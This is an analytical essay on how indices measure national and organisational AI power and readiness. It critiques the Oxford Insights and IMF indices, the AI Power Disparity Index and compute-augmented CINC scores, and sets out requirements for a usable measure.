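The British consultancy Oxford Insights ranks 195 governments in its Government AI Readiness Index. The 2025 edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), uses 69 indicators in six pillars to measure how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. The United States comes first and China eighth, up from 23rd a year earlier. But Oxford Insights changed both what the index measures and its method between the two editions, so the rise doesn't show how much China itself changed.

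China's rank depends heavily on its score for public sector adoption of AI, which is only 49 out of 100, below Bhutan's 73. Its scores for AI infrastructure and for the development and spread of AI are both the second highest in the world. Although the index doesn't simply average its six pillars, a plain average would put China twelfth, or third if public sector adoption were left out. Iida and colleagues think the index probably underrates China, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI.

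Readiness indices may also measure little more than wealth. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, for example, includes fixed telephone lines, mobile subscriptions, postal reliability and years of schooling. Rich countries score higher on nearly all of these. Puerta Pereira lists the use of broad indicators instead of AI-specific ones as a limitation of both the IMF's index and Oxford Insights'.

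There is little direct evidence on whether AI preparedness indices measure anything beyond wealth. Shin's AI term, built from parts of the IMF index, rose with income, but the test used GDP as the outcome, so it could not answer this question. Hanson and Sigman's letter test would be a better model because it compared equally rich countries. Researchers could similarly test whether countries with higher readiness scores put more AI systems into use than equally rich countries with lower scores.

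The Oxford Insights ranking does depart from wealth in places, but not always for reassuring reasons.

| Country | Overall rank | Policy capacity | AI infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 26 | 39.0 | 69.0 |
| India | 27 | 96.0 | 63.3 |
| Nigeria | 70 | 80.5 | 39.1 |
| Rwanda | 74 | 73.0 | 33.9 |
| Kuwait | 83 | 35.0 | 53.3 |

Nigeria and Rwanda rank above Kuwait, a far richer country, despite much weaker infrastructure. Their advantage comes largely from policy capacity. Iida and colleagues attribute Nigeria's score in that pillar to more investment in its AI sector, detailed policy documents and a stated intention to cooperate with other countries. Investment may well produce results, but writing a document or stating an intention takes little effort. It is hard to believe that Nigeria's government can do twice as much with AI policy as Switzerland's.

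### An index of power between actors

The AI Power Disparity Index is the only one of these designs that starts from a theory of power. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, treat power as a relationship between two actors and so reject a single figure for anyone's total power. They describe A's power over B with a list of six items, most of them from Dahl:

(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

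The bases are A's resources, and the means are the ways A can use them. The scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect. The degree is how far A changes the probability of each action, which is Dahl's subtraction. The costs are what A gives up to exert influence and what B loses by complying or refusing.

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, the base of the government's power was its legal authority, and the means was the supply chain designation. The scope included the terms on which Anthropic would let the military use its models. The degree would be how much the designation raised the chance that Anthropic gave way. A count of chips would cover only part of one of these, the company's bases of power.

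Kim and colleagues begin with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relationships. Each relationship has six items, so there are 72 entries. They suggest the final index might split the technology sector into ten actors, which would make 13 actors in total, 156 relationships and 936 entries.

They leave the choice of indicators to panels of experts from all four groups, who use a version of the Delphi method. Experts answer questionnaires anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity matters because some participants have power over others. An academic whose laboratory depends on a company's grants might not contradict that company's representative in a meeting. But experts who agree may still be wrong, and those from technology companies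 would help decide how to measure their own employers' power.

The index has no scores yet, and good data may never exist for the hardest entries. Kim and colleagues give the example of counting an actor's press releases to measure its means of influencing the political agenda, but concede that the count would not fully capture the actor's influence. The degree is even harder to measure, as Dahl conceded. Treating government as one actor would also hide a leader's use of AI to escape parliament's control, unless the experts split that group too. Still, the design comes much closer to measuring power than the other indices do, and its list of items would be useful even to someone who filled in only a few of the 72 entries.

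### Dashboards without a total

Some publishers refuse to calculate a total. The AI Power Atlas, an early prototype announced in *New Tool for Researching AI Power Balance Across Countries*, scores about 20 countries separately on compute, models, talent, data, industrial adoption and governance. Each score is a range with a level of confidence, and the map shows "unknown" where the evidence is too thin. It also shows which countries depend on others for chips, equipment, energy and models. Stanford's tool, by contrast, fills gaps in the data with the other countries' median, so a country that would have come last on an indicator gains by not reporting it.

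Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a separate annual report that presents each measure on its own. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. By the usual conversion, people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The American lead in compute is much larger, at about seven to one, so an average of the two leads would misrepresent both.

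Clancy and Naugle propose four measures of AI power: a country's total computing capacity, and its number of leading models in the latest generation, in the last three generations and in all generations. They measure sovereignty separately, as the share of computing capacity and models that the country controls. Suppose a country uses eight units of compute, two of its own and six from abroad, so its sovereignty in compute is 0.25. If foreign suppliers cut it off, its sovereignty rises to 1 while its compute falls by three-quarters. An average of the two could therefore rise when the country lost most of its compute.

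### Adding compute to the CINC

A simple way to bring an old index up to date is to add compute to the CINC as a seventh component with the same weight as the other six:

New score = (6 × CINC + share of world compute) / 7

In 2007 the United States had a CINC score of 0.1421 and China 0.1986. Epoch AI's estimates of where AI chips ended up between 2022 and 2026 give compute shares of 0.72 and 0.10. The new scores are

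United States: (0.853 + 0.72) / 7 = 0.225

China: (1.191 + 0.10) / 7 = 0.184

Adding compute turns a clear Chinese lead into a clear American one. The calculation mixes resources from 2007 with chips sold up to 19 years later, so it shows how the formula behaves but does not measure which country was stronger in any year.

The American lead disappears if the index maker multiplies the components instead of adding them. A weighted geometric average, which raises the CINC score to the power 6/7 and the compute share to the power 1/7, gives 0.179 for the United States and 0.180 for China.

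With a plain average, the order depends on the weight of compute. The two countries are level when the weight is

(0.1986 − 0.1421) / [(0.72 − 0.10) + (0.1986 − 0.1421)] = 8.4 percent

and the United States leads at any higher weight. Seven equal components give compute 14.3 percent. No theory says whether the right weight is 5 percent or 15, so no theory says which country should lead.

The latest CINC release, version 7.0, ends in 2022. Rounded public statistics for that year approximate the six shares, although the project's own figures will differ somewhat. For instance, the urban figures here include small towns, which the project leaves out.

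| Approximate share of the world total, 2022 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military expenditure | 39% | 13% |
| Military personnel | 7% | 10% |
| Iron and steel production | 4% | 54% |
| Primary energy consumption | 16% | 26% |
| Total population | 4% | 18% |
| Urban population | 6% | 20% |
| Average | 12.7% | 23.5% |

With the same compute shares, the United States now scores 0.211 and China 0.216. Rounding alone could produce a larger gap, so the two are level. Compute now changes the order at a weight of about 15 percent, up from about 8 percent. The data are closer in date than before but still don't cover the same period, since the compute figures run to 2026.

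Steel accounts for most of China's lead. If compute replaced steel instead of being added as another component, the United States would score 0.240 and China 0.162. That replacement could be defended as a sensible update, but so could keeping steel, because armies still need ships and shells.

The result also depends on how the analyst counts compute. The next table repeats the calculation using counts by known clusters, counts by owner, and the highest estimate of smuggled chips. Each cell gives the American score and then the Chinese one.

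| Count of compute | Shares | CINC 2007, plain | CINC 2007, geometric | 2022 estimate, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips ended up, 2022–2026 | 0.72 / 0.10 | 0.225 / 0.184 | 0.179 / 0.180 | 0.211 / 0.216 |
| Known clusters, May 2025 | 0.75 / 0.15 | 0.229 / 0.192 | 0.180 / 0.191 | 0.216 / 0.223 |
| Owners, end of 2025 | 0.71 / 0.055 | 0.223 / 0.178 | 0.179 / 0.165 | 0.210 / 0.209 |
| Owners, with most smuggling | 0.71 / 0.14 | 0.223 / 0.190 | 0.179 / 0.189 | 0.210 / 0.221 |

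The American figure by owner covers only five companies, so it is slightly low. With the 2007 scores and a plain average, the United States leads under every count. In the other two columns the leader changes with the count, and in several cells the gap is too small to be meaningful. An analyst who published only one of these 12 results could report an American lead, a Chinese lead or a tie.

### What a usable measure needs

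Anyone measuring AI-driven power should specify whose power they are measuring and what kind of control they mean. Fierce Network removed the European Union from its ranking because the previous edition had counted the same factories and data centers twice, once for the EU and once for Germany, France and other members. An index can likewise count the same compute more than once if it adds up totals by location, ownership and use. "American AI power" is too vague to measure, but the compute that the US government could deny to Chinese companies within six months is specific enough to estimate.

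Each component also needs a causal explanation of how it produces that control. For compute, the explanation is that a company with more chips can train larger models and run more copies of them. Fattorini and colleagues also count the number of AI laws toward vibrancy, and the United States had passed 23 by 2023. That number has no such explanation, because a law can strengthen a government against companies or protect companies from the government, and a count treats both as the same gain.

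Where one input limits the others, the formula should use the scarcest one, as with the dies and memory stacks that go into a chip. People often recommend geometric averages to penalize bottlenecks, and Fierce Network used one for this purpose, but they only penalize a weakness more heavily than arithmetic averages do. If a country that already lacked the electricity to run all its chips doubled its stock of chips, a geometric average of chips and electricity would still rise by 41 percent.

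An actor's score should stay stable when other actors enter or grow. CINC scores don't, because they depend on which countries are in the comparison group. Min-max scaling has a related problem, because it scores each country relative to the highest and lowest values. In 2023, private investment in AI was $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China. If the lowest country had almost none, China's score on that indicator was about 12 out of 100. If American investment doubled and Chinese investment grew by half, China's score would fall to about 9. If Stanford dropped the United States from the list, China's score would rise to 100, because China ranked second. Ratios between two actors' actual amounts avoid this problem.

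Published figures need ranges, because even basic statistics can change a great deal. Fierce Network notes that China's reported robot density dropped from 567 to 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers after the International Federation of Robotics adopted new Chinese labor-market data. A similar revision would presumably lower the 470 published for 2023. Indices can also contain mistakes. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) lists China as sixth in the Oxford Insights index in December 2025, with 75.55 points. A month later, Oxford Insights withdrew the scores as incorrect, and China became eighth. An index should not rank one country above another when their ranges overlap.

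Annual updates are too slow for compute. The November 2025 release of Stanford's tool covered data through 2024, and Stanford HAI plans the next update for the end of 2026. If the world's stock of compute triples every year, it grew 2.7-fold between the end of 2024 and the November release. Quarterly figures seem feasible for chips, since estimates rely partly on company earnings, but not for state capacity. The parts of an index would therefore need different schedules. Whenever the method changes, the publisher should recalculate at least one earlier year so that readers can distinguish a change in the country from a change in the index.

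Finally, the index maker should set a test in advance, specifying the prediction, the rule for judging it and a simpler measure that the index must outperform. For example, before a new export rule took effect, an analyst could use the index to rank companies by how much compute they would lose, then check the ranking a year later. If company size alone predicted the losses equally well, the index would have added nothing. Index makers will probably find this the least attractive of the seven requirements, because their index might fail the test.

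### One index or several series

A single index has advantages. Kim and colleagues point out that the Human Development Index helped to widen economic policy beyond growth and income, and that US antitrust authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to assess market dominance. A memorable number attracts more attention than a table of 20 series. Its makers must also state how they weight its components. Someone who concludes from the six scores in the AI Power Atlas that the United States leads has also weighted those scores, but without stating the weights.

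In the trial calculation, reasonable choices produced every possible ranking, which is a strong argument against relying on one index. Adjustable weights, which Stanford's tool offers, let readers see how the ranking changes, but they also let a government or company choose the weights that favor it. They don't help if the index omits an important component.

Governments may also try to raise their scores. Iida and colleagues write that national governments use their index as a benchmark, and they invite countries to submit evidence for the next edition. These submissions could fill gaps in the data, but they may also reward governments that are good at describing their own work. An index of power that rewarded a country's total compute would have worse consequences. A government could raise its score by subsidizing one large company's data centers, which would concentrate power within the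 country. Rival governments could treat the rising score as a threat and start buying chips of their own.

Separate series reduce this risk but don't remove it, because a government can pursue a larger share of world compute as easily as a higher composite score. Pursuing a better score is not always bad. Kim and colleagues cite an index of how openly AI developers describe their models, and developers became more transparent on average after it appeared. Improving that score required the openness the index makers wanted, whereas increasing a country's share of compute could add to the concentration of power that worries those measuring it.

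Separate series seem better for tracking AI-driven concentration of power, at least until a composite index has passed a test set in advance. Totals still make sense within a single domain such as compute, where a publisher could report how much compute an actor can run with the electricity available and how much it would keep if foreign suppliers refused to serve it, with a range for each. Anyone who wants an overall ranking can calculate one from the published series, but will have to choose and defend the weights.
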